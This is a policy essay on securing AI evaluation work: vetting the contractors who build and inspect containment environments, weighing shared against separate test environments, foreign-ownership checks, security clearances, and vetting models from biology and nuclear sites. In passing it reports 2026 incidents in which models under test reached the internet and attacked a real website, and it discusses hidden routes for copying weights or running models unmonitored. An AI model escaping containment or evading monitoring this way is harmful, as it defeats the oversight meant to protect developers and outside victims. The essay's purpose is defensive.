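An inspector mainly reads information, and the developer worries about where that information will go next. A security clearance is a judgement about that risk, so it suits the inspection role reasonably well. A builder mainly writes. It produces network settings that the developer and strangers on the internet depend on, and it may not need to see any secrets to do this. Showing the network plan to every engineer in the building would do little harm, but letting a careless one change it could do a lot. A clearance is evidence that an engineer won't talk about the plan, but it's hardly evidence that the engineer can carry it out.

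Biba's rules wouldn't have caught the 2026 mistakes either. The report separates external threats, in which one part of a system corrupts another, from internal ones, in which a part is itself "malicious or, more likely, incorrect". It leaves internal threats to verification, because rules about who may read or write can't deal with them. The rules also depend on someone having already checked that the system works. But Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November 2026 that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. The people who set up the machines were presumably authorized to do so.

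So for containment, it is more useful to check the environment itself. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that people and AI systems try to break the controls before anyone relies on them, and that AI systems do so only where they couldn't harm critical systems if they went too far. The agencies also tell developers to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting the agents resume.

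### A dishonest builder and a dishonest inspector

The argument so far assumes that builders are honest and that inspectors might leak. It is weaker if a builder deliberately leaves a hidden way in. The builder could then read the model's work or run the model unobserved, and could copy the weights if the developer has put them on the builder's machines. In their guidance, the agencies ask developers to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights or using a model without monitoring. Testing the environment is less reliable for finding deliberate openings than accidental ones, because a saboteur can design an opening that stays closed until the tests are over.

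Biba's report also raises an objection. It accepts that the reasons for restricting who may change a file differ from the reasons for restricting who may read it. But it argues that someone who can be relied on not to reveal information is unlikely to alter it maliciously, so it recommends judging people in much the same way for both purposes. If this is right, a clearance gives a developer some evidence about whether a builder would plant a hidden way in.

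A clearance probably does tell the developer something about the risk of malice, although the report offers no data on this, and a person might well have a motive for one betrayal and not the other. But a discreet engineer isn't necessarily a competent one, and the known containment failures of 2026 were due to poor competence and judgement. A clearance is therefore worth adding for a builder whose machines will hold weights or other secrets, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for testing the environment. The case for a clearance is weaker if the weights stay with the developer, because a saboteur would then gain less from a hidden way in.

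An inspector may keep every secret and still tamper with results, for example by deleting an alarming transcript or by describing a dangerous model as harmless to please the client. The Bell–LaPadula secrecy rules would even permit some tampering, because they let users write to files above their own level. Under those rules alone, somebody with no clearance could alter a top-secret finding that they weren't allowed to read.

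Since so few people see an inspector's evidence, a second inspector who can rerun the tests, or at least read the original transcripts, is a better safeguard than a deeper background check on the first. But giving another party access raises the risk of a leak. A developer can't minimize both this risk and the risk of an unreliable inspection, and it will be tempted to guard against the leak because a leak would harm the developer itself.

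Inspectors can damage a system's defences as well as its records. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of an American critical infrastructure organization in which government testers first got in through a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a server. An outside firm had left it there after an earlier security assessment. An inspector that installs anything on a developer's machines poses some of the same risks as the builder, and somebody should check its work as they would the builder's.

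A clearance protects against leaks by inspectors and, to some extent, against misuse by inspectors and sabotage by builders. It does little to prevent false assurances and almost nothing to prevent honest mistakes in containment.

### One shared environment or four separate ones

After several disclosures named Irregular, The Next Web argued that "the concentration is the risk, not the misconfiguration". Simple arithmetic supports part of this claim. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has published real failure rates.

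Suppose four labs each use a separate containment environment with a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. Now suppose all four labs instead hire the same specialist, whose single environment has a 1% chance of failing in a given year but exposes all four labs if it does.

| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of labs affected | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
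| Chance that at least one lab is affected | 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078 | 0.01 |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.02⁴ = 0.00000016 | 0.01 |

Sharing an environment halves the expected number of labs affected, but it makes a failure at all four labs 62,500 times as likely. Which matters more depends on how bad a joint failure would be. If one lab's failure does 1 unit of harm and harms simply add up, a joint failure does 4 units, and sharing is the better choice. Separate environments have an expected harm of about 0.08 units. Sharing has a 0.01 chance of a joint failure, so it becomes the worse choice only if that failure does more than about 8 units of harm, which is twice the harm of four unconnected failures.

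A joint failure could do more harm than four separate ones. All four labs might have to stop their hacking tests in the same week, with no unaffected environment to move to, while new models still needed testing. The victims might all need the same few experts. But a joint failure could also do less harm. Several developers' models attacked the same real website through Irregular's exercise, so some of the damage fell repeatedly on one victim.

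If a single escape could be catastrophic, the shared environment is the better choice on these numbers, because the chance that at least one lab is affected is 1% with sharing and nearly 8% without. Relying on one shared environment is alarming mainly when the labs need one another as backups, or when the harm grows faster than the number of labs affected.

One questionable assumption is that the specialist is twice as reliable as the labs. It may be, since it does this work every day, but Irregular's record hardly proves it. If the shared environment also had a 2% chance of failing, the expected number of labs affected would be 0.08 with or without sharing. Sharing would then create a 2% chance of a failure affecting all the labs at once, without reducing the average.

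It is also doubtful that the separate environments would fail independently. Labs may run the same commercial software, and the flaws that let OpenAI's models out in July were in another company's product. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each lab's 2% comes from a flaw in software that all four use. The expected number of labs affected is still 0.08, but the chance of a joint failure rises from 0.00000016 to about 0.001. Sharing a builder would then make a joint failure about 10 times as likely, rather than 62,500 times.

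A good argument for a shared builder is that it can fix a fault for everyone at once. Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular corrected its configuration error the same day, according to EconoTimes. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after Anthropic had reported the problem. Four separate builders would each have had to hear the news, work out whether they had the same fault and fix it themselves.

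A shared environment also has more people who might notice something wrong. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each lab has a 20% chance per month of spotting a fault in the environment it uses. If four labs share one environment, the chance that at least one of them spots the fault rises to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). But this advantage depends on the labs looking independently and the contractor passing on what any of them finds. In 2026 Irregular had several clients, and for months none of them noticed the open connection.

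A quick repair doesn't undo earlier attacks, and a firm that tests models for several developers can make all their tests less realistic with one decision. The Next Web reported that after the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process. That was prudent, but tests without internet access can be less realistic.

The reply works less well for a shared inspector. If the inspector's standard test misses a dangerous ability, it can give four developers the same false assurance. The inspector could also correct the test for all four at once, but the flaw is harder to notice than a containment failure, because an escape leaves traces, while a missed ability results in a clean report that gives nobody a reason to look again.

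## Checking who owns and controls a contractor

Whoever owns a small firm that supplies test environments to several developers can replace the firm's managers, read its reports and redirect its work. The US government has a procedure for finding out whether a contractor has foreign owners and keeping those owners away from sensitive work. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the procedure has historically applied only to companies with facility clearances, which they need for classified contracts. A developer can still use it as a guide when checking a contractor's owners.

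### What counts as foreign control

A company can be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) without having a foreign majority shareholder. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, it is enough that a foreign interest could direct the company's management or operations in a way that may give unauthorized people access to classified information or worsen the company's work on a classified contract. This power may come from shares, a contract or influence over who sits on the board, and it counts even if nobody has used it.

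This definition covers failures of integrity as well as secrecy, but damage to integrity counts only if a foreign interest has the power to cause it.

The company has to answer nine yes-or-no questions on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025):

| Question | What the company must disclose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign ownership of any class of its shares or capital, direct or indirect | 5% |
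| 2 | Its own stakes in foreign businesses | 10% |
| 3 | Foreign directors or managers | Any |
| 4 | Foreign power to choose directors or managers, or to control decisions | Any, even if unused |
| 5 | Contracts or understandings with foreign persons | Any |
| 6 | Debts or other obligations to foreign persons | Any |
| 7 | Income from foreign persons in the last fiscal year | 5% from one, or 15% from all together |
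| 8 | Managers who also work for or represent foreign persons | Any |
| 9 | Anything else that could give a foreign person harmful influence | Any |

The table follows the May 2025 revision. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision from February 2026. Jones writes in *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, that the newer revision still has nine questions and the same thresholds for foreign ownership and income.

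A "yes" doesn't disqualify a company, but lying on the form is a federal crime. Almost any firm with a foreign customer must answer yes to question 5. The paperwork required with each yes matters more than the answer itself, such as shareholder agreements, a chart of every entity above the company, and a list of owners by citizenship and voting rights. If the 5% sits in accounts that hide the real owners, the company must identify the foreign institutions behind them and disclose whether any investor has influenced management appointments or strategy.

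A government security agency (for most defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency) then weighs eight factors together. Three concern the company's past: any espionage against US targets, any penalties for transferring technology without permission, and its compliance with US laws and contracts. The agency also considers how sensitive the information is, how large the foreign stake is and who ultimately holds it, whether a foreign government owns any of the company, and what security agreements the United States has with the countries involved. The last factor covers any other signs of foreign control.

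None of the eight is about technical ability. The compliance record comes closest. It might reveal a firm that had broken its contracts, but not one that had built an insecure network while following a badly written contract.

### What the foreign owner has to give up

If the agency finds that a company is under FOCI, the company can't get access to classified information until it has dealt with the problem. When the influence comes from something other than ownership, it might repay a loan, end a contract, find more domestic customers or separate the part of the business that does classified work. For foreign shareholders, the rule for defence contractors, 32 CFR 117.11, which eCFR also publishes, provides five standard arrangements:

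| Arrangement | When it fits | What the foreign owner gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat | Access to classified information, and any post from which it could influence classified work | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | Unauthorized access to classified information | Its votes and its seat |
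| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | A majority on the board, and unauthorized access | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | Same | Its votes, and nearly all influence over management | Legal title, profits and a possible veto over a few major decisions |
| Voting trust | Same | Its votes, its influence and legal title to the shares | Profits and the same possible veto |

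A board resolution is mainly a promise by the company's own directors, who name the foreign shareholder and certify every year that it won't see classified information. A security control agreement adds at least one outside director, who must be a US citizen with a clearance. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner still takes part in ordinary business decisions, so the government has to trust the company to keep those decisions separate from its classified work.

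Proxy agreements and voting trusts go much further. The owner hands its votes to US citizens who have government approval, a security clearance and no previous dealings with the company or the owner. These citizens join the board and run the company without taking orders from the owner. The owner may keep the right to approve a merger, the sale of most of the company's assets, large mortgages, dissolution or bankruptcy. Because the owner has so little influence left, neither arrangement limits the classified work the company can do.

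All the arrangements except the board resolution require the board to have a permanent security committee. The committee meets government officials at least once a year, and its chairman must report every breach, including accidental ones. The agency can also demand extra plans, including an electronic communications plan with a detailed network description and a configuration diagram. This plan is the closest the procedure comes to inspecting a containment environment, but its purpose is to separate the contractor's networks from its foreign parent's. The agency could therefore accept a diagram that leaves out an open route from a test machine to the internet.

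In exceptional cases, the government may let a company work on a single, narrowly defined classified contract without any of these arrangements. A contracting agency must first attest that the company's access is essential.

### Owners from allied countries

A company under a special security agreement needs further approval to access the most sensitive information, which includes Top Secret material, special access programs, intelligence sources, codes and nuclear weapons data. The security agency must determine that the access is consistent with US national security, and for some categories another agency must agree. For example, the Director of National Intelligence controls intelligence sources, and the Department of Energy controls nuclear data.

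Congress removed this hurdle for some allies in a 2018 law, and the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) put the change into effect. The exemption covers US companies whose owners are in the national technology and industrial base, a group of countries that the United States treats as part of its own defence industry. *DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*, a law firm's summary, lists the foreign members at the time as Britain, Canada and Australia. Congress later added New Zealand, so US companies with New Zealand owners should now qualify too.

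The exemption covers only the extra determination. A British-owned company still has to fill in the form, go through the review and accept a special security agreement. To qualify for the exemption, its ultimate parent and every company in between must be in member countries. A British firm with an owner in Singapore or Israel wouldn't qualify, because neither country is a member.

### A worked example

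Suppose Northgate Evaluations, an invented US company, wants a contract to build an isolated network on which a defence agency will test AI models. The work requires access to information classified as Secret. Northgate has these shareholders:

| Shareholder | Stake | Seats on the board of five |
|---|---|---|
| Two founders, both US citizens | 38% | 2 |
| US venture fund with only American investors | 27% | 2 |
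| Dutch software company | 22% | 1, held by one of its managers |
| Canadian pension fund | 7% | None |
| Employees, all US citizens | 6% | None |

Northgate also earns 9% of its revenue from a German client and 4% from a Japanese one. It has no foreign debts or subsidiaries.

The contractor must answer yes to question 1 because both foreign stakes are above 5%. It must also answer yes to questions 3, 4 and 8 because of the Dutch director, and to question 5 because of the foreign clients. On question 7, the German client's 9% is above the limit for a single foreign source, although the total of 13% is below the 15% limit for all foreign sources combined.

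The Canadian fund has no board seat and too few votes to win one, so a board resolution would be enough if it were the only foreign shareholder. The Dutch company has a board seat but not control, so a security control agreement fits. Northgate would probably sign one covering the whole company. It would add a cleared American outside director and set up a security committee that excludes the Dutch director, whose role would otherwise stay the same. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation* cautions that a minority owner may need stricter treatment if it has extra rights, such as a veto over the board's decisions.

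If the Dutch company bought out the venture fund, it would have 49% of the shares and three of the five seats, so the agency would very likely conclude that it controls Northgate. Under a special security agreement, the Dutch company would have to give up its majority on the board. If the contract later required Top Secret information, the government would also have to make the national security determination. A proxy agreement would avoid the need for that determination, but the Dutch company would have paid for 49% of a business it could no longer direct. A British buyer with no parent company elsewhere could choose the special security agreement without needing the determination.

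### Unclassified contracts, and why AI developers are exempt

Section 847 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020, which Congress passed in 2019, requires the Pentagon to extend its ownership checks beyond classified work to companies with larger unclassified contracts. The aim, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence Disclosure Requirements* (2026), is to prevent contractors from endangering sensitive data, systems or processes. That aim fits an AI developer's concerns better than a rule about classified documents would, since a containment environment is a sensitive system even if nothing in it is secret.

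The Pentagon took more than six years to propose a rule for carrying this out. The proposed rule, published on May 7, 2026, could affect as many as 37,740 contractors and subcontractors, according to an estimate cited in the law firm Wiley's alert *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026). They would have to disclose their owners before receiving an award of more than $5 million and keep the information up to date, as Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026) explains. If the government found a risk, the contractor would have 90 days to mitigate it, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures*. Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided otherwise.

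The rule was still a proposal in July 2026. CODSIA (2026), a coalition of defence industry associations, supports its objective in a submission dated July 6, the day the public comment period ended. Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next defence authorization act would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000. The lower threshold could cover many specialist AI evaluation contracts that are too small to meet the $5 million one.

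Even the lower threshold would apply only to defence contracts. When an AI developer uses its own money to hire a contractor to test a commercial model, no government contract triggers either check. The developer may hire a firm regardless of who owns it, as long as the developer obeys other laws such as sanctions and export controls. A duty could arise indirectly if the developer subcontracted part of a large defence contract, though the exemption for commercial products might apply. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign purchase of an American evaluation contractor, but a developer doesn't need its approval to hire a contractor that is already foreign.

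A developer could still copy much of the procedure into its contracts. It could ask every bidder the nine questions, request the same documents, and reserve the right to cancel if the ownership changes. It would have less power than the government to enforce honest answers. The criminal penalty on the form is for lying to a federal agency, so a developer would have to rely on its contract and ordinary fraud law. It also couldn't get clearances for outside directors, although it could insist on independent ones.

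### What the test would look at in Irregular's case

The FOCI rule applies to US entities, so an examiner would first establish which Irregular company was going to sign the contract and which company owned the other. Israeli start-ups with American investors often have an American parent that owns an Israeli subsidiary, but in some the Israeli company owns the American one.

If Irregular's parent company is American, the investors who led its funding would mostly count as domestic, unless enough of the money in their funds was foreign. The founders' shares would count as foreign if the founders aren't US citizens. The company would have to disclose its Israeli subsidiary, any foreign citizens among its managers, and its work for the UK and the European Union. Foreign income is probably less of a problem, since most of the company's income comes from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the founders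 had a minority of the votes and a seat on the board, a security control agreement might be enough. If they controlled the company, it would need at least a special security agreement.

If the parent is Israeli, its US subsidiary would have a foreign owner whatever the investors' nationality. The examiner would then check who controlled the Israeli company, but the likely result would be a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust. So it isn't enough to know that Irregular's lead investors are American. Founders can also keep most of the votes when investors have put in most of the money.

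A proxy agreement would suit Irregular badly. The firm has about 50 people and its founders run it, so the agreement would exclude from management the people whose expertise the client wanted to buy. Proxy agreements work well for a foreign conglomerate that only wants the profits from an American factory. A separate US subsidiary with its own cleared engineers would be more practical, though it would lack much of the Tel Aviv staff's experience.

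Where a contractor's engineers work could cause more trouble than who owns its shares. If a US subsidiary wanted engineers in Tel Aviv to build its environments, the agency could require one plan for the engineers' services, another for separating the networks and a third for keeping foreign employees away from information they weren't authorized to see. The subsidiary also generally couldn't share an address with its foreign parent or sister company.

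An outsider can learn some of who owns and controls a contractor from public records. Israel's companies register lists the shareholders and directors of private companies, but Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, doesn't publish shareholders' names. Public records in either place wouldn't normally reveal a side agreement that gives an investor a veto. A prospective client can find out much more, because it can refuse to sign until it has seen the shareholder agreements and a full list of owners.

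### What ownership checks catch and what they miss

The best argument for checking ownership is that owners outlast the people they employ. A developer may know and trust a contractor's engineers, but a new owner can replace them or demand copies of their work. The check can also reveal this power before anyone has used it, which is valuable with espionage because a developer might never discover the damage. The first step usually takes little time. The Pentagon estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average, although a company with a complicated structure will need far longer to gather the documents.

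Ownership matters most when the contractor holds something a foreign competitor or government would want, such as a model's weights or a developer's training methods. It matters less for a firm that only supplies a network for the model to attack.

A developer shouldn't rely on the FOCI test alone to check a contractor's ownership, because the test doesn't cover domestic conflicts of interest. An American venture fund might own shares in both an evaluation contractor and one of the developers whose models it judges. The contractor could then have a reason to be lenient with that developer, or to share what it learned about a rival, but the fund's holdings wouldn't require a "yes" to any question on the form. A developer or regulator choosing an inspector should therefore ask about all large owners and what else they own.

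The more serious objection is that the check doesn't detect incompetence. If Irregular had operated under a proxy agreement throughout 2026, with approved Americans on its board and a security committee reporting to the government every year, the test machines would still have been connected to the internet. The proxy holders would have been responsible for keeping the foreign owners out, and their required qualifications would not have equipped them to notice an open connection.

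Firms with a security committee, annual reviews and written network plans plausibly tend to be more careful in general, but I know of no evidence for this in AI testing. In a small firm, the extra work could also take up the time of the few people who know how to check a network. Strict rules might also drive away foreign specialists when there are few of any nationality. An ownership check is worth doing for a containment contract because it costs little, but the developer should test the environment just as thoroughly after a clean result.

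### Excluding an American company

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, as a "supply chain risk" because of a dispute over how the military could use its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, traces the dispute to Anthropic's contracts, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by February 27. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3.

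The Pentagon relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from purchases involving national security systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The first law concerns sabotage or manipulation by "an adversary", while the second covers "any person", which makes it easier to apply to a domestic company. Neither requires the supplier to have a foreign owner. But when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended the first designation in March, it noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

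Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

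The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act on September 25, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorized military work. The court also considered balancing the risks of new technology part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

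Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The court hadn't decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

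The majority was concerned about integrity, fearing that a supplier might change its product in a way the customer didn't want. A customer can reasonably worry about this whoever owns the supplier. But the Pentagon inferred the risk from a disagreement over contract terms, and an evaluation contractor could similarly be judged a risk if it refused to run a test it considered unsafe. Refusing to connect a model to the internet, for example, might be what a developer should want from whoever builds its containment.

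## Vetting people and premises

A contractor with acceptable owners can still employ someone who sells a developer's secrets. Governments reduce this risk by investigating the people who do sensitive work and approving the buildings where they do it. An AI developer can't simply order the same checks for a test, because US law reserves most of them for classified work.

### How a person gets a US clearance

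A person can get a US security clearance only if a government agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors them for a job that needs one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

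Officials called adjudicators then judge the results under 13 guidelines. Three are about loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The others are outside activities, personal conduct, sexual behaviour, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information and use of information technology. Adjudicators usually consider a problem under one guideline alongside the rest of the person's life and how long ago the problem occurred. The guideline on information technology covers breaking the rules for using computers. It doesn't assess technical skill, so an engineer who configures networks badly but has never broken those rules passes it.

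The process takes more than half a year on average. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported these figures for contractors' staff, which DCSA presented to an industry committee in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

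Other official figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 40 days for Secret investigations and 60 for Top Secret ones, but it counts only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out adjudication. Neither set of figures is fully reliable. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found inaccurate or incomplete clearance statistics when it checked one quarter of fiscal 2024, and traced some of the errors to a DCSA miscalculation.

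AI testing moves much faster than security clearance. SecureBio had one week with the unguarded versions of GPT-5.5, so an inspector that needed new Top Secret clearances would have had to start the clearance process about eight months earlier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the government's hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis.

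The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years, but it now uses continuous vetting, which runs automated searches of criminal, financial and terrorism records. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. The searches are only useful if somebody follows up the alerts, and the number of alerts awaiting investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026. Some people with unresolved alerts keep working in trusted positions, though the alerts can stop them from moving to a new contract.

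### The British levels

Britain has four main levels of vetting:

| Level | Main checks | What it allows | Nearest US equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | Ordinary government work | Basic check for federal employment |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Adds a questionnaire and searches of police and security service records | Work close to public figures at risk, or unescorted access to sites that terrorists might attack | None |
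| Security Check (SC) | Adds a check of credit and finances | Regular, unsupervised access to Secret material | Secret |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Adds a long interview, a full financial review and enquiries with people who know the applicant | Regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material | Top Secret |

The BPSS isn't formally a clearance, and an employer can carry out the checks itself, so a developer could require something like it from any contractor now. The three higher levels need a sponsor, as in the United States. Residence in Britain usually matters more than citizenship for an SC, because officials can't check the records of someone who has recently arrived.

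The CTC is the most interesting vetting level for containment because where a person works can determine whether they need it, even if they never see a secret document. Someone who configures an AI test network is in a similar position.

### Facility clearances and secure rooms

The government grants a company a facility clearance only after checking that it is organized under US law, has a record of honest dealing and has addressed any foreign control. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme all need personal clearances. The company must also train its staff, inspect itself and report suspicious behaviour.

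The company needs separate approval, beyond its facility clearance, to keep classified material on its premises. For the most sensitive intelligence, it needs a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. An agency reviews the plans and inspects the finished room, including its walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing, before accrediting it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes typical precautions, such as guards at the entrance, computers with no link to outside networks, and a ban on phones and fitness trackers.

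These rooms could help with containment as well as secrecy. If a machine has no physical link to the outside, a wrong software setting can't put its model online. But the people who accredit a room focus mostly on stopping others from listening in or carrying secrets out. The computers need a separate approval, and many secure rooms connect to classified networks that span several agencies. A hacking test on a machine with such a connection would put government systems within the model's reach. The developer would need to ask for a room with an isolated network and test the isolation.

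Secure rooms are expensive and unpleasant to work in, but few people would have to use them. Sella Nevo, who led an earlier RAND report on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI companies doesn't require direct access to the weights of the most advanced models.

### Why most AI testing doesn't qualify

A company can't sponsor itself for a facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that the company needs access to classified information. Most model weights and most tests are unclassified, so a developer can't get a clearance for the engineer who guards its weights just because it considers them more dangerous than many official secrets.

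Some AI companies have staff with security clearances because they also do classified work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that manages clearances for employees on government programmes. Those employees would presumably be as trustworthy on an unclassified test. But a developer that required clearances for all its tests could use only people who already had one for some other reason, and a small evaluation contractor may have no such staff.

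The government has started to address this gap. In early June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in October. The permitted help includes "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't specify who would be checked or what the company would learn about them.

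The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out three ways to vet people. The government could extend full clearances to AI researchers whose work is of national interest, even without a federal contract. It could investigate people without granting a clearance and let the company decide who gets access. Or the company could submit names for a search of security databases and receive a pass or fail result.

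A full clearance is the most thorough option, but it is open only to US citizens and would add to DCSA's backlog. An investigation without a clearance could cover foreign nationals, though DCSA would need new legal authority to do it. The database search is the quickest and reveals the least about anyone's private life, and it may be the only practical choice for a test that lasts a week.

Companies can also do their own vetting, but employment law makes it hard to do in secret. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most of the leading developers are based, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. These rules are a reasonable protection against false accusations, but they also mean that an investigator who suspects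 a candidate of working for a foreign intelligence service may have to tell the candidate so. If the government did this vetting, it could keep the evidence secret and send the company only a recommendation.

### Vetting for dangerous germs

Biology laboratories and nuclear power plants have long had rules for people whose work is dangerous but mostly unclassified. In the laboratories, these rules apply to anyone with access to the germs and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin, that the US government lists as "select agents".

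The current rule, eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, bars laboratories from giving anyone access to these materials without federal approval. The applicant sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, whose analysts search criminal, immigration, mental health and national security records. The health or agriculture department then decides whether to grant access. Approval lasts up to three years, and applicants can appeal a refusal.

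Most grounds for refusal are matters of record. They include a conviction or pending charge for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful presence in the country, commitment to a mental institution, and a dishonourable discharge. Reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power can also be enough. Foreigners with legal status are eligible, but nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism must be permanent residents.

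A laboratory that handles the most dangerous biological agents must also assess applicants itself. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests interviewing applicants and asking their referees about honesty, judgement and conflicting loyalties. It also suggests asking about technical competence and willingness to follow safety rules, which a clearance investigation doesn't assess. Once someone has access, colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

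An AI version of this regime would start with a list of models or kinds of access. Covered frontier models would be an obvious choice, and anyone who could copy their weights or run them without safeguards would need approval. Under the biological rule, a person has access to an agent if they have the "ability to gain possession" of it, so an AI version would cover a system administrator who could copy the weights but never had.

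The number of people to vet might be hard to manage. The Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 approved people nationwide at the end of 2024. About 50,000 people, more than five times as many, had unfiltered access to Anthropic's models through its feedback platforms. A vetting rule like this would force developers to cut that number drastically, which might be its greatest benefit.

Some details would transfer badly to AI work. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), anyone who has used marijuana in the past year can be refused, even in states where it is legal. Many engineers in San Francisco would presumably have to stop using it. Applicants must also be in the United States when they apply, which would exclude Irregular's staff in Tel Aviv.

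More seriously, the regime would leave out many builders. Someone who has no way to access a select agent doesn't need approval and may enter the laboratory with an escort. By the same logic, an engineer who set up the target network for a hacking test wouldn't need approval if the weights stayed on the developer's servers, even though that engineer's mistake could let the model reach the internet.

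### Vetting at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants vet people based on the harm they could do. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires authorization for anyone who wants to enter the protected areas without an escort, and for anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely.

The company that runs a nuclear plant vets people and decides whether to grant them access, under rules set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Access Authorization* lists reviews of military, criminal, credit and education history, interviews with referees, drug and alcohol tests, and psychological screening. Once people have access, supervisors trained to notice changes in behaviour watch for signs that they are no longer fit to work, and the company tests them for drugs at random. Separate rules limit working hours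 in certain safety-related jobs to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue.

This suits containment much better than the select-agent rule does. An AI version would cover anyone who could change the test network, switch off its monitoring or override the stop switch, whether or not that person could see the weights. The developer would vet its own staff and its contractors' staff, and a regulator would inspect the vetting. Limits on working hours would also make sense for software engineers, because Irregular typically has only two or three days to deliver results. A background check can't show whether someone checking network routes at the end of the second night is too tired to do it reliably.

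Access authorization doesn't establish that a person can do the job. The NRC separately requires reactor operators to pass a written examination and an operating test before they get a licence. A developer could test builders in a similar way by giving each engineer a practice network with several hidden routes to the internet and counting how many the engineer finds. The developer would learn more about an engineer's containment skills from an afternoon of this than from eight months of investigation.

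| | Select-agent model for AI | Nuclear-plant model for AI |
|---|---|---|
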